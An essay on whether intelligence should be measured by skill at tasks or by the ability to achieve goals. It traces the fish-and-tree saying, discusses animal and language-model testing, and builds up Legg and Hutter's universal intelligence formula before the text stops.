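# The fish and the tree: should intelligence be measured by skill at a task or by the ability to achieve goals?

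## What does the saying about the fish and the tree claim?

Intelligence has no agreed definition. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about seventy from dictionaries, psychologists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), and they did not claim the list was complete. Anyone who tests an animal, a pupil or a computer program has to decide beforehand what counts as a good result, and that depends on the definition they use. A psychologist may look for high marks on a set of mental tests, while many AI researchers look for the ability to achieve goals in many different settings and care much less about how the system does it.

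People debating how to measure intelligence often cite a popular saying about a fish and a tree. It claims that "Everybody is a genius," but that "if you judge a fish by its ability to climb a tree," the fish will "live its whole life believing that it is stupid." People share it on posters and online, usually under Albert Einstein's name, and mostly use it to criticize schools. It is easy to agree with as a complaint about schools, but harder to assess as a view of intelligence because it combines several claims, some much better than others.

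### Where the saying comes from

Einstein almost certainly never said the line about the fish and the tree. Garson O'Toole, who runs Quote Investigator, a website that traces quotations to their sources, has found no evidence that he did. In *Einstein said this?*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2012) reported that the words are missing from *The Ultimate Quotable Einstein*, the main reference book for Einstein quotations. The earliest printing he could find was in Matthew Kelly's 2004 self-help book *The Rhythm of Life*, which uses the line to ask readers what their own genius is. Kelly credits it to Einstein, so he may well have picked it up somewhere else. A car forum post dated 22 January 2004 has nearly the same words, but forum signatures also appear under old posts, so the words may be newer than that date.

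*USA Today* also rejected the attribution in April 2021, but that adds little because the reporter drew on O'Toole's book and website, as O'Toole (2021) told the same mailing list in *USA Today Fact Check article on Einstein attributed quotation*. The better argument is that people have combed through Einstein's writings since he died in 1955, and nobody has found the line in any source from the half-century after his death.

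The idea that everybody is a genius also fits poorly with Einstein's known views. Pettigrew (2022), in *Why we should forget Einstein's tree-climbing fish*, went through a collection of Einstein's writings and found a 1952 statement that a century produces only a few enlightened people with lucid minds and good taste. In a 1936 address, Einstein said schools should put the general ability to think independently ahead of special training.

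The idea behind the saying is much older than the wording. Quote Investigator traces it to a fable in the *Journal of Education* by Amos Dolbear, an American physicist and inventor who taught at Tufts. The website dates the fable to 1898 in its text and to October 1899 in its note. The later date is almost certainly right. The note places the fable in volume 50, number 14. A library catalogue dates a *Book Review* in number 2 of that volume to July 1899, and number 18 opens with a piece titled "A November Harmony". At roughly one number a week, number 14 falls in October 1899.

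Dolbear imagines a school for animals. The school's theory is that a good animal should do one thing as well as another, so the teachers make each pupil spend its time on whatever it does worst. To graduate, every animal must climb, swim, run and fly at the required speeds. The duck has to practise running for so long that its swimming muscles waste away, and it leaves school hardly able to swim. The eagle cannot climb a tree, and when it shows that it can reach the top anyway, the teachers give it a demerit for not going up in the prescribed way. An odd eel with large fins, which can run, swim, climb and fly a little, finishes first in the class.

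George Reavis, the superintendent of schools in Cincinnati, told a similar story in "The Animal School" in 1940, and a reprint came out in 1999, five years before Kelly's book. It may have helped produce the modern wording, though nobody has shown the link. The modern saying leaves out most of the story's animals. In Dolbear's version, one fish, the eel, can climb.

The saying is weaker without the eagle. The fish cannot reach the top of the tree by any route, so its failure shows only that the task did not suit it. The eagle reaches the top without climbing, so it fails if the teacher grades skill at the task of climbing but passes if the teacher grades the ability to achieve the goal of reaching the top. Dolbear plainly sides with the eagle.

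The eel makes the fable harder to use as an argument for measuring intelligence by the ability to achieve goals. Dolbear means its prize as a joke, because the school rewards an animal that is mediocre at everything. But several serious definitions of intelligence reward breadth, and on some of them an animal that gets by in water, on land and in the air would rank above a superb swimmer that is helpless anywhere else.

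### What follows from a bad test

Someone who repeats the saying might mean any of these:

- A test can miss what the tester wants to measure.
- A creature should face tests of the things it is built for.
- Everyone is a genius at something.

A test can fail to measure what it is meant to measure. If a tester uses climbing to measure how clever a fish is, the fish will fail because it has no limbs, however clever it is.

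If climbing is a bad test of a fish's intelligence, so is swimming. The fish would do well in a swimming race, but the result would depend on its fins and muscle. A good test would separate a clever fish from a dull fish with the same body. Sometimes, though, it makes sense to give everyone the same task, whether or not it suits them. A fruit grower hiring pickers needs to know who can climb trees, so a climbing test measures the right thing.

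A bad test also doesn't show that anybody is a genius. If a climbing score carries no information about a fish's intelligence, a score of zero leaves open whether the fish is stupid or brilliant. Even if a school let every pupil sit an exam in their strongest subject, most of the results would be ordinary, and somebody would come last.

Pettigrew, who teaches English at Cape Breton University, grants that people are better at some things than at others, but argues that this does not make them geniuses. Shakespeare and Darwin were geniuses, but an uncle who can hit a decent golf shot is not. The saying obscures this difference because it doesn't specify whom the fish is being compared with. Every fish is a marvellous swimmer compared with squirrels, but most are average compared with other fish. Since people are all one species, the comparison with other people is normally the one that matters.

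Howard Gardner, the psychologist behind the theory of multiple intelligences, makes a more careful claim than the one that everyone is a genius. In the wording that Legg and Hutter collected, he counts as an intelligence any ability to solve problems or create products that some culture values. If he is right, people can be intelligent in ways that school exams don't measure, but it doesn't follow that everyone is highly intelligent in at least one way. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so strengths are not spread evenly among people.

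Pettigrew worries more about the advice to stick to what you are built for. He thinks it harms education, because the point of education is to teach people things they cannot yet do. Understanding Pythagoras' theorem or writing a decent essay on a play takes work rather than a special kind of brain. He accepts that people differ in aptitude and that a small minority have cognitive impairments, but the saying suggests that many subjects are closed to most people from birth.

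I think Pettigrew wins most of this argument.

Practice cannot give a fish arms, but a pupil who fails at algebra usually has what is needed to learn it. A modest version of the advice still holds, because practice takes time and some people need more of it than others. Dolbear's duck, for example, spent hours on running that it could have spent swimming.

### The salmon objection

Kaeli Swift, who studies crows and their relatives, objects instead that the saying equates intelligence with success (*What is “intelligence”?*, on her blog Corvid Research). Chinook salmon are very good at finding smaller fish to eat, moving from salt water to fresh, and fighting their way upstream to breed. This makes them successful, which is all that counts in evolution, but it does not make them geniuses. She thinks calling them geniuses treats intelligence as evolution's goal and ranks species by how much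 of it they have.

Swift defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems flexibly through cognition rather than instinct or trial-and-error learning, which she says is the usual definition in her field. A pigeon picks out specks of food on a pavement, a squirrel stores food for the winter, and a bee dances to tell other bees where the flowers are. Swift does not count these behaviors as intelligent, because the animals act by instinct and cannot carry the skill over to situations they did not evolve to deal with. New Caledonian crows have shown more flexibility. In one experiment, they watched objects hanging in front of a fan and worked out the objects' properties from the way they moved, a problem they are unlikely to meet in the wild.

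Her objection applies to the claim that "everybody is a genius", but not to the point about bad tests. A biologist could accept all of it and still think that tree-climbing is a poor way to test a fish.

It also weakens the case for measuring intelligence by goals less than it might seem to. Success in Swift's sense means surviving and breeding in the conditions the species evolved for. The salmon does this by following an inherited routine that works in one kind of life, so it would also score low on a measure that covered many kinds of environment. The two approaches actually disagree about whether it matters how an animal solved a problem. Swift thinks it does, so she gives no credit to an animal that succeeded by trial and error, which would get full credit on a measure of goals achieved. Her exclusion of trial and error is disputable, since several of the psychologists in Legg and Hutter's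 collection make learning from experience central to intelligence, and trial and error is one way to do that.

### Five candidate definitions

An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a fish, a person or a chess program. Its environment is everything outside it that responds to its actions, including any task that a tester sets. A goal is an outcome that the agent acts to bring about. Resources are what the agent has to work with apart from its thinking: its body, tools, money, allies and authority. Dolbear's eagle wanted to reach the treetop, and its resources included wings. The fish lacks the resources to get there, but we can't infer anything about its thinking from that alone.

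Legg and Hutter doubt that any definition of intelligence is objectively correct, though they think some are clearly more concise, precise and general than others. Five definitions matter most here.

The narrowest definition treats intelligence as skill at a task or a set of tasks. The psychologist Edwin Boring gave an extreme version in 1923: "Intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests." This definition is easy to apply, but it rules out the complaint that a tree-climbing test misjudges the fish, because if intelligence is the score, no test can mismeasure it. Less extreme versions require good results over a broad range of tasks. In either form, only the agent's performance matters, whether the skill came from instinct, memory or years of drill.

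Another answer is general cognitive ability, meaning capacities such as reasoning, memory and learning, as distinct from body, tools, wealth or office. A statement signed by 52 experts, which Legg and Hutter reprint, describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. The psychologist Arthur Jensen identified intelligence with a general factor that runs through all types of performance. Psychologists call this factor g and use it to describe the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. On this view, test scores are evidence of the ability, but they can mislead. A fish's failure to climb therefore doesn't count against its intelligence, because it has no limbs. Swift's definition is of this kind but is stricter about trial and error.

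Legg and Hutter themselves define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Without the words "wide range," a salmon in its home river would qualify. They based the definition on what the other definitions had in common, which usually treat intelligence as a property of an agent dealing with an environment, relate it to the agent's success at some objective, and make it depend on how well the agent adapts when objectives and environments change. They have also expressed their definition as a mathematical formula. Other AI researchers add restrictions. Ray Kurzweil requires the agent to make the best use of limited resources, including time. John McCarthy counts only "the computational part" of the ability to achieve goals, so the eagle's wings would not count toward its intelligence.

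A stronger version defines intelligence as the ability to win, which means getting the outcome the agent wants despite any obstacles, including other agents who want something else. On this view, a general who loses a war does badly even if his plan was brilliant and would have worked in most other wars. The psychologist Robert Sternberg has a similar but milder idea called "successful intelligence", which he defines as skill in achieving whatever you want to attain in your life, within your own society and culture. Some people go further and speak of gaining power over the outcomes that matter, but critics could object that this describes power instead of intelligence.

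Finally, intelligence might be efficient learning, meaning how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. If two chess players are equally strong, but one started last year and the other twenty years ago, most people would say the newcomer has the quicker mind. Herbert Woodrow, an early psychologist, called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", and the AI researcher Roger Schank said that it means getting better over time. Both focus on the gain in skill rather than its level, though neither mentions efficiency.

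Legg and Hutter argue that the ability to learn is already implicit in their definition of intelligence, because it helps an agent succeed in a wide range of environments. That is true of an agent that starts out knowing little, but one with a lot of built-in knowledge could succeed in many environments while learning very little.

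## When does failing a task show a lack of intelligence?

Failing a test is stronger evidence of low intelligence the more often dull subjects fail it compared with clever ones. Suppose 80 percent of dull animals fail a puzzle and 20 percent of clever ones do. A failure then multiplies the odds that an animal is dull by 80/20, or four. All fish, dull or clever, fail to climb a tree, so the multiplier is one and the failure doesn't change the odds.

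Most real tests fall between these cases. Suppose the puzzle box has a latch that three-quarters of the animals, clever and dull alike, cannot grip. Those animals all fail, and the rest fail at the same rates as before, so the overall failure rate is now 95 percent for dull animals and 80 percent for clever ones. A failure therefore multiplies the odds that an animal is dull by only about 1.2. A pass is still as strong evidence of cleverness as before, because clever animals still pass four times as often as dull ones (20 percent against 5, compared with 80 against 20 earlier). One success on a better test can therefore outweigh many failures on a bad one.

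A low score is therefore evidence of low ability only if the subject can meet every other demand of the test. The subject must perceive the materials, make the required movements, want the reward, and have the background knowledge the tester assumes.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what a subject does on a test, from competence, which is the knowledge or capacity behind it. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", but someone who speaks only English cannot follow Mandarin because they don't know the language. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected the distinction, while those who study infants and animals use it all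 the time.

Babies may drop their favorite toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that things fall. To separate these explanations, psychologists put on puppet shows for infants in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The infants stared longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them. A longer stare is fairly weak evidence, but it is hard to explain if infants expect nothing in particular of unsupported objects.

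A fairer test can also confirm the original conclusion. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers never learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, and his vocabulary stayed far smaller than that of children with similar experience. Because signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract, his failure is much stronger evidence of a lack of intelligence than a failure to speak.

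Hidden competence matters most to someone who equates intelligence with cognitive ability. The goal-achievement definition counts only what the agent achieves, but it covers so many environments that one badly chosen task has little effect on the result.

### Animals that passed a changed test

Elephants have large brains and complex social lives, but they had done poorly on earlier tests of insight, the sudden solution of a problem without trial and error. Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011), in *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, suspected that the tests were at fault. They tested three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington: two females, aged 33 and 61, and a seven-year-old male called Kandula. First they put fruit outside the bars of the indoor enclosure and gave the elephants bamboo sticks. None of the elephants used a stick to reach the fruit, though all handled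 sticks well and scratched themselves with them.

The team then hung fruit from a cable in the yard, too high for a trunk to reach. They left out sticks and an object to stand on, a plastic cube for Kandula and an aluminum tub for the females. Kandula did not get the fruit in the first six sessions. In the seventh he walked away from the fruit, came back a minute later, rolled the cube underneath it, put his front feet on the cube and pulled the branch down. The next day he used the cube nine times, including once to reach blossoms on a tree at the edge of the yard. He later fetched it from a passage where it was out of sight when he entered the yard, and when the researchers took it away he used a tractor tire instead.

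Foerder and colleagues think the elephants failed because of the sticks. An elephant finds food by smell and touch with the tip of its trunk, but it has to curl the tip back to hold a stick. If they are right, a tester who asks whether an elephant will reach with a stick is like the teachers in Dolbear's fable, who gave the eagle a demerit for flying to the treetop.

The evidence for this is weaker than the story suggests. The two females never moved their tub in 28 sessions, and that can't be because sticks are awkward to use. Only the third elephant, Kandula, succeeded in a way that reversed the verdict, and he had already learned to stand on a tub and had played with the cube. Whether he showed insight also depends on the definition. According to *The irreconcilability of insight*, a review of animal studies, some researchers require an animal to build mental scenarios, while others accept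 a spontaneous combination of behaviors it already has. Kandula clearly meets the looser standard.

Pigeons provide better evidence, because experimenters changed their test by degrees. In a matching task, the bird sees a sample picture and then has to peck whichever of two other pictures is the same. A bird can learn this by rote, so the real test uses new pictures. For years, pigeons did badly at this, while chimpanzees and monkeys did well. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) describes an experiment in which different groups of pigeons had to peck the sample 0, 1, 10 or 20 times before the choices appeared. With new pictures, the 0- and 1-peck groups failed, the 10-peck group succeeded, and the 20-peck group did as well as it had with old ones.

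The likely explanation is that a pigeon tends to treat the whole display as one pattern and memorize which side to peck, and that 20 pecks make it attend to the sample separately. A second experiment fits this explanation. Pigeons trained with two pictures failed on new ones even after 20 pecks, but pigeons trained with three succeeded. Two pictures make only four possible displays, which a bird can memorize, whereas three make twelve. With 20 pecks and three pictures, the pigeons' results looked the same as monkeys'.

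Rats mostly failed visual matching tasks when the pictures were new, but later experimenters had more success using odors. Rats tested with odors also formed a learning set, meaning that practice on many problems of one kind made them quick at new problems of that kind. In *Can Rats Acquire an Olfactory Learning Set?*, Slotnick, Hanford and Hodos trained rats to choose between two odors, repeatedly introducing new pairs, until the rats made almost no errors. Control rats that had practised only one pair performed at chance on their first trials with new odors.

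Fagan and Olton, in *Spatial Learning Set Acquisition in Rats*, noted that researchers had readily shown learning sets in rats only with smell. This suggested an ability tied to that one sense, but rats might instead be general learners with poor eyesight. To find out, Fagan and Olton built a test around the layout of rooms. The same problem arises with the fish, because a tester who switches to the task it does best may measure a specialty rather than general intelligence.

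### Macphail's demand

Euan Macphail, a psychologist at the University of York, discussed reversals like these in Macphail (1987), *The comparative psychology of intelligence*. He argued that nobody should infer a difference in intellect between two species until they have ruled out differences in senses, movement and motivation, which psychologists call contextual variables. Experimenters cannot simply equalize these variables, because it makes no sense to say that a goldfish and a rat are equally hungry. They can vary them instead, though few researchers had done so. If one species fails at every level of hunger while another succeeds across a wide range, hunger is probably not the reason for the failure.

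His main example concerned disappointment. Rats that had been running down an alley for 256 food pellets slowed sharply when the reward fell to 16, and ran more slowly than rats that had only ever received 16. Goldfish whose reward fell from 40 worms to 4 did not slow down. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman concluded that rats form expectations and fish do not. But rats also fail to show the effect in some conditions, for example when the reward in a runway changes from strong to weak sugar solution. Bitterman later found that goldfish learn to associate a color with the angle of a line shown on it, the kind of link between stimuli that he had said fish could not form.

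After surveying many such cases, Macphail proposed what he called the null hypothesis, that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intellect, either in kind or in degree. He made an exception for humans because they have language. On this view, a fish is as intelligent as a monkey, even though the monkey climbs better.

Few of Macphail's colleagues accepted this. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue from research on birds that intelligence does vary between species. *Arthropod Intelligence?* cites a finding that monkeys and apes, but not pigeons, learn a sorting task faster when they can solve it by attending to a single feature. Macphail's argument also has a logical gap. Experiments that find no difference are evidence that none exists only if they would have detected a real one, and Macphail himself complained that most of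 them were too poorly controlled to do so.

His demand is sounder than his hypothesis, and it applies to successes as well as failures. Solving a problem does not show that a chimpanzee is cleverer than an untested pigeon. Pigeons have since solved versions of several famous chimpanzee problems, including one that requires standing on a box to reach a banana. Kandula's use of the cube therefore does not show that elephants are cleverer than pigeons.

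### What one test reveals about a person

Narrow tests are still useful. They are cheap, and a tester can control the conditions closely, which is why pigeon researchers use tasks as narrow as matching pictures. In people, a score on one test also helps to predict scores on others, because of the general factor, g.

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compares intelligence with physical strength. He gives a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and math scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, and 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands. A correlation of 1 would mean that one score predicted the other perfectly, and 0 would mean that it didn't help predict the other. He argues that if strength is a useful concept, intelligence is too.

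With a correlation of 0.72, one score accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.72 squared is 0.52). Someone two standard deviations above average on the verbal test, roughly the top 2 percent, will on average be 1.44 standard deviations above average in mathematics, around the top 7 or 8 percent. The verbal score therefore helps predict the mathematics score, but plenty of brilliant writers can still struggle with algebra. Some of the overlap also comes from things other than cognitive ability, and Alexander lists schooling, health and skill at taking tests.

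A person's SAT reading score helps predict their mathematics score because the person comes from the population in which the two were found to correlate. People share a basic brain design, and most who sit the SAT have spent years in school, so whatever makes one person better than another at reading is likely to affect their mathematics too. A fish or a computer program may not share those causes, so the correlation may not hold for them. Similarly, a person with a strong right hand nearly always has a strong left one, but a male fiddler crab has one enormous claw and one small one, which we could not have predicted from data on human hands.

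Alexander extends the idea to other species and to machines. He notes that humans beat chimpanzees, cows and fish on both halves of the SAT. This is weak evidence, because animals that cannot read score nothing on any written test. In a group that mixed them with people, crossword scores would correlate just as well with SAT scores. He gives better evidence when he says that later versions of GPT, OpenAI's language model, beat earlier ones on both halves, and that animals with more neurons do better at many different things. A claim about models or species needs observations of models or species like these. Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, similarly claim that a general factor accounts for most of the differences between primate species. Even if they are right, the result would not carry over to fish,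 because primates are close relatives with similar hands and eyes.

### Chess champions and chess programs

The opposite mistake is to credit a specialist with general intelligence. Alexander reports that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test, which puts him in the top 1 percent. Alexander is surprised both that the best chess player in the world scored so high on a different test and that he did not score higher. Still, someone who knew only that Kasparov was world champion would have been right to guess that he was clever in other ways.

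In 1997 Kasparov lost a match to Deep Blue, a computer that IBM had built to play chess. Deep Blue could not attempt a single question on an IQ test, though it would have deserved a higher estimate of intelligence than Kasparov if chess skill meant the same thing in a machine as in a person. A human champion uses memory, reasoning and learning that are also useful for other tasks. IBM's engineers gave Deep Blue fast hardware and a method for searching through chess moves, so its skill at chess was real but not linked to other abilities.

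Firestone collects similar cases from before 2020. One system beat champion quiz players and then placed Toronto in the United States. Others solved college-level mathematics problems but failed to add seven ones. People find such errors bizarre because a person who can do the harder task can nearly always do the easier one. The sensible response is to test the machine on each ability directly.

### Human-centered bias in testing language models

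People who test language models, the programs behind chatbots, mostly worry about overestimating them. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that underestimating them gets too little attention. Researchers ask whether a model that does well has merely memorized the answers, but they rarely ask whether something unrelated to a model's competence made it fail.

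In one example, Hu and Frank compared two ways to test a model's grammar. A researcher can show the model the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better English, or check which sentence the model assigns the higher probability. The second method often gave better results. Answering the question takes the extra skill of making an explicit judgment about grammar, and many people who speak correctly would struggle to explain why their sentences are correct.

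Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of measuring other minds against an inflated picture of our own. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* identifies this habit as a threat to comparisons between people and neural networks.

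Analogies between strings of letters are a harder case. Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat the average person at solving them. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet, and took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, and that the models counted badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf favor this explanation, but only as a possibility.

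A critic could say that counting isn't a separate skill here, because keeping track of an unfamiliar order is part of reasoning by analogy, and so the models failed at reasoning by analogy itself. Millière and Rathkopf answer that we should look inside the model. A failure is excusable if it comes from parts that play no role when the model succeeds at the task in normal conditions. That is a good principle, but it is hard to apply to systems that researchers only partly understand.

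They also object to dismissing a model's success because its method isn't one people use, a habit they call mechanistic chauvinism. A program that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, however strange the procedure, while one that looks up memorized sums can't, because it fails on any sum outside its list. They care how a subject solved the problem only because some methods work on new cases and others don't. This seems a better reason to care than resemblance to humans, and anyone who defines intelligence as success in many environments can accept it too.

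### When the excuse runs out

Anyone determined to excuse a failure can always find a reason. Macphail acknowledged this in a passage that Colombo and Scarf quote: "There is no finite catalogue of potentially relevant contextual variables." *Macphail (1987) Revisited* is sympathetic to his hypothesis but concedes that it may be impossible to disprove. If we blame every failure on the test, then calling the fish a genius rules out nothing that the fish might do.

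An excuse for failing a task can be tested by naming the obstacle and removing it. The claim that pigeons ignored the sample led to the prediction that they should succeed if they were made to peck it more. If they had still failed after 20 pecks with three training pictures, that excuse would have been ruled out.

A well-designed task can also rule out several other explanations for failure at once. Roger Thomas, a psychologist at the University of Georgia, described such an experiment in a reply to Macphail, *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*. He gave rats 300 problems in which they had to pick the odd one out, with five trials on each problem. From early in training the rats beat chance on the second trial, so evidently they could perceive the objects and make the response, and they wanted the reward. But they never beat chance on the first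 trial, where only a grasp of oddness would have helped. They were quickly learning which object was rewarded in each new problem. Thomas also complained that a journal had rejected the study partly because the result was negative, a practice that would keep evidence that could refute Macphail from being published.

Thomas's result rules out poor senses, clumsy bodies and lack of appetite as explanations for the failure, but other explanations remain possible. Later experimenters had rats dig for sugar pellets in scented sand, and found evidence that the rats could apply a closely related concept, sameness, to new scents. A good negative result is therefore strong but not conclusive evidence that an animal lacks an ability.

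Firestone gives an example of a machine failure that the usual excuses don't explain. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same. All nine performed at or near chance, although they easily learned to judge whether one shape was inside another. On one same-or-different problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. Blurry vision was not the cause, the networks had the same two answers to choose from as people did, and ducklings, pigeons and insects can manage similar tasks. Firestone concludes that networks of this design differ deeply from people. The finding does not count against networks of other designs, which might do better.

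A tester can also give so much help that the help becomes part of the result. Perhaps the 20 pecks revealed a concept the pigeons already had, or perhaps they taught the pigeons that concept. Colombo and Scarf accept that pigeons and monkeys have the same basic capacities, but they treat the amount of help each species needs as a real difference in degree. Monkeys managed the matching task with one response to the sample and two training pictures. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, this difference should count, because an animal that succeeds only when someone has set up the problem carefully will achieve its goals in fewer environments.

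Goldfish will nose a colored target for food, so an experimenter can check that a particular fish sees the colors, reaches the targets and wants the reward. The experimenter could then offer three targets and reward the odd one out, using new colors for each problem and varying the fish's hunger, the size of the reward and the length of training. If the fish never beats chance on the first trial of a new problem, while others of its species with the same training do, it is worse than they are at this kind of reasoning. To blame the test instead, a critic would have to identify an obstacle that affects this fish but not the others.

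## Can the ability to achieve goals be turned into a measure?

We can misjudge an animal or a machine by testing it on one badly chosen task, so anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals needs to combine results from many environments into one score. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes a formula for this. Whether the formula succeeds depends mostly on whether it gives each environment the right weight.

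### From ten definitions to one

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter started from ten definitions of intelligence by psychologists. W. F. Dearborn defined it as the capacity to learn or to profit by experience, and W. V. Bingham as the ability to solve new problems. David Wechsler, who designed some of the standard IQ tests, wrote of acting purposefully, thinking rationally and dealing effectively with the environment. Legg and Hutter inferred that a person who profits from experience or deals effectively with the environment must have some goal, though the psychologists leave open which one. They also reasoned that nobody needs to learn or adapt in surroundings they already know completely, so an intelligent person must be able to cope with a range of situations they can't fully foresee. This is why their definition includes the phrase "wide range of environments".

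Legg and Hutter picked these ten definitions because they saw a similar outlook in them, which partly explains why the definitions agree. Some of the ten also emphasize other things. D. K. Simonton, for example, defines intelligence as a set of cognitive capacities, such as memory and problem solving, that let someone thrive in any environment, while Legg and Hutter's definition includes the thriving but not the capacities.

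Legg and Hutter deliberately leave specific capacities out of their definition. They agree that an agent would achieve less without the reasoning, planning and learning that the 52 experts listed, but they regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities. Different tasks require different capacities, and a machine might succeed through some that people lack. Defining intelligence by a capacity can also leave that capacity undefined. L. M. Terman, for example, defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly but did not explain what abstract thinking is.

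Achieving a goal can be an effect of intelligence, but it can have other causes too. People achieve goals with money and physical strength as well as thought, just as a sprinter's time depends on the wind as well as strong legs. Anyone who measures intelligence by the goals achieved has to exclude the influence of these other causes.

### Four other wordings

Several other AI researchers in Legg and Hutter's collection also define intelligence by what an agent achieves, but small differences in wording change which agents qualify. John McCarthy calls it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." The word "computational" excludes the tailwind, just as it excluded the eagle's wings. Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition has no such restriction, but their formula nearly does, because it represents the agent only as a rule for choosing actions, so its muscles or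 wings must count as part of the environment.

Ben Goertzel's definition is "Achieving complex goals in complex environments." A rat pressing a lever for food would not meet this higher standard. But the definition doesn't require success across a wide range of environments, so an agent could qualify by doing well in a few demanding ones. Legg and Hutter instead give most weight to simple environments. They also warn that a complex environment need not be difficult. If it gave the full reward whatever the agent did, an agent that did nothing would do perfectly. Goertzel's definition excludes that case because it requires complex goals.

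Ray Kurzweil adds efficiency, because his definition includes the use of limited resources, including time. By that definition, a system that solves a puzzle in a second is more intelligent than one that takes a year. Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources." His definition doesn't mention goals, and read literally, it excludes a machine that already has all the knowledge and computing power its task requires.

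Legg and Hutter think the definition of intelligence should not include limits on computing. If the limits are unavoidable, every agent faces them and the definition doesn't need to mention them. If someone found a way around them, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human mental abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

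The rat is a good argument about brain size, but it doesn't settle whether speed should count. In their formula the environment waits for each action, so a machine that thought for a century about every chess move would score the same as one that made the same moves at once. Few people would call the two equally intelligent. Molina (2026), in *What is an intelligent system?*, is closer to Kurzweil, describing a rational agent as one that seeks the best results its limited resources allow. The formula does reflect how much experience an agent needs, because an agent that learns from fewer attempts collects more reward.

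### Building the formula

The agent and its environment take turns. In each cycle the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. AI researchers call this setting reinforcement learning.

Legg and Hutter give the example of a guessing game. The player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time, while each of the other guesses is right a quarter of the time. But if each coin lands heads 80 percent of the time, the best guess is two heads, which has a 64 percent chance of being right, against 32 percent for one head. A player who keeps count of the results will notice this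 and switch to guessing two heads.

Legg and Hutter measure an agent's success in one environment by the total reward it can expect there, which they call V. They use the expected total because an intelligent choice can turn out badly. Suppose a man lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" You get the note whenever you say yes. By the thirteenth note, "yes" is the sensible answer, but the man secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. Someone less intelligent, who hasn't spotted the pattern, might say "no" and survive. Over many environments, this kind of luck should even out.

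The timing of rewards matters too. One agent might quickly find a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another might explore for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 in each, and then earn 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent has 90 and the second only 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. The usual way to compare them is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate. If each reward is worth 95 percent of what it would have been a cycle earlier, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter reject this because, whatever the rate, some tasks require planning further ahead. They instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, and each environment determines how its rewards are spread over time.

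They take the wide range to be every environment that a computer could simulate, including those with chance events. These environments can't all have the same weight, because there are infinitely many of them and any equal weight above zero would add up to infinity.

Legg and Hutter choose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on it implicitly. If the question is what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, because each number is 2 more than the last. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers and then 58. We reject 58 only because its formula is much more complicated. If simple environments get more weight, an agent that prefers simple explanations will do best on average.

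They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, or K, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. A trillion zeros in a row have a low K, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A long string of random digits has a high K, because a program usually has to contain the whole string to print it. The K of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it.

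The weight of each environment is 2 to the power of minus K, so every extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. To find an agent's universal intelligence, multiply its V in each environment by the weight of that environment and add up the results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ

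Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score. The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score also lies between 0 and 1.

### How the formula ranks agents

An agent that acts at random gets some reward, because some environments reward it whatever it does. But its total reward is low because it never exploits a pattern.

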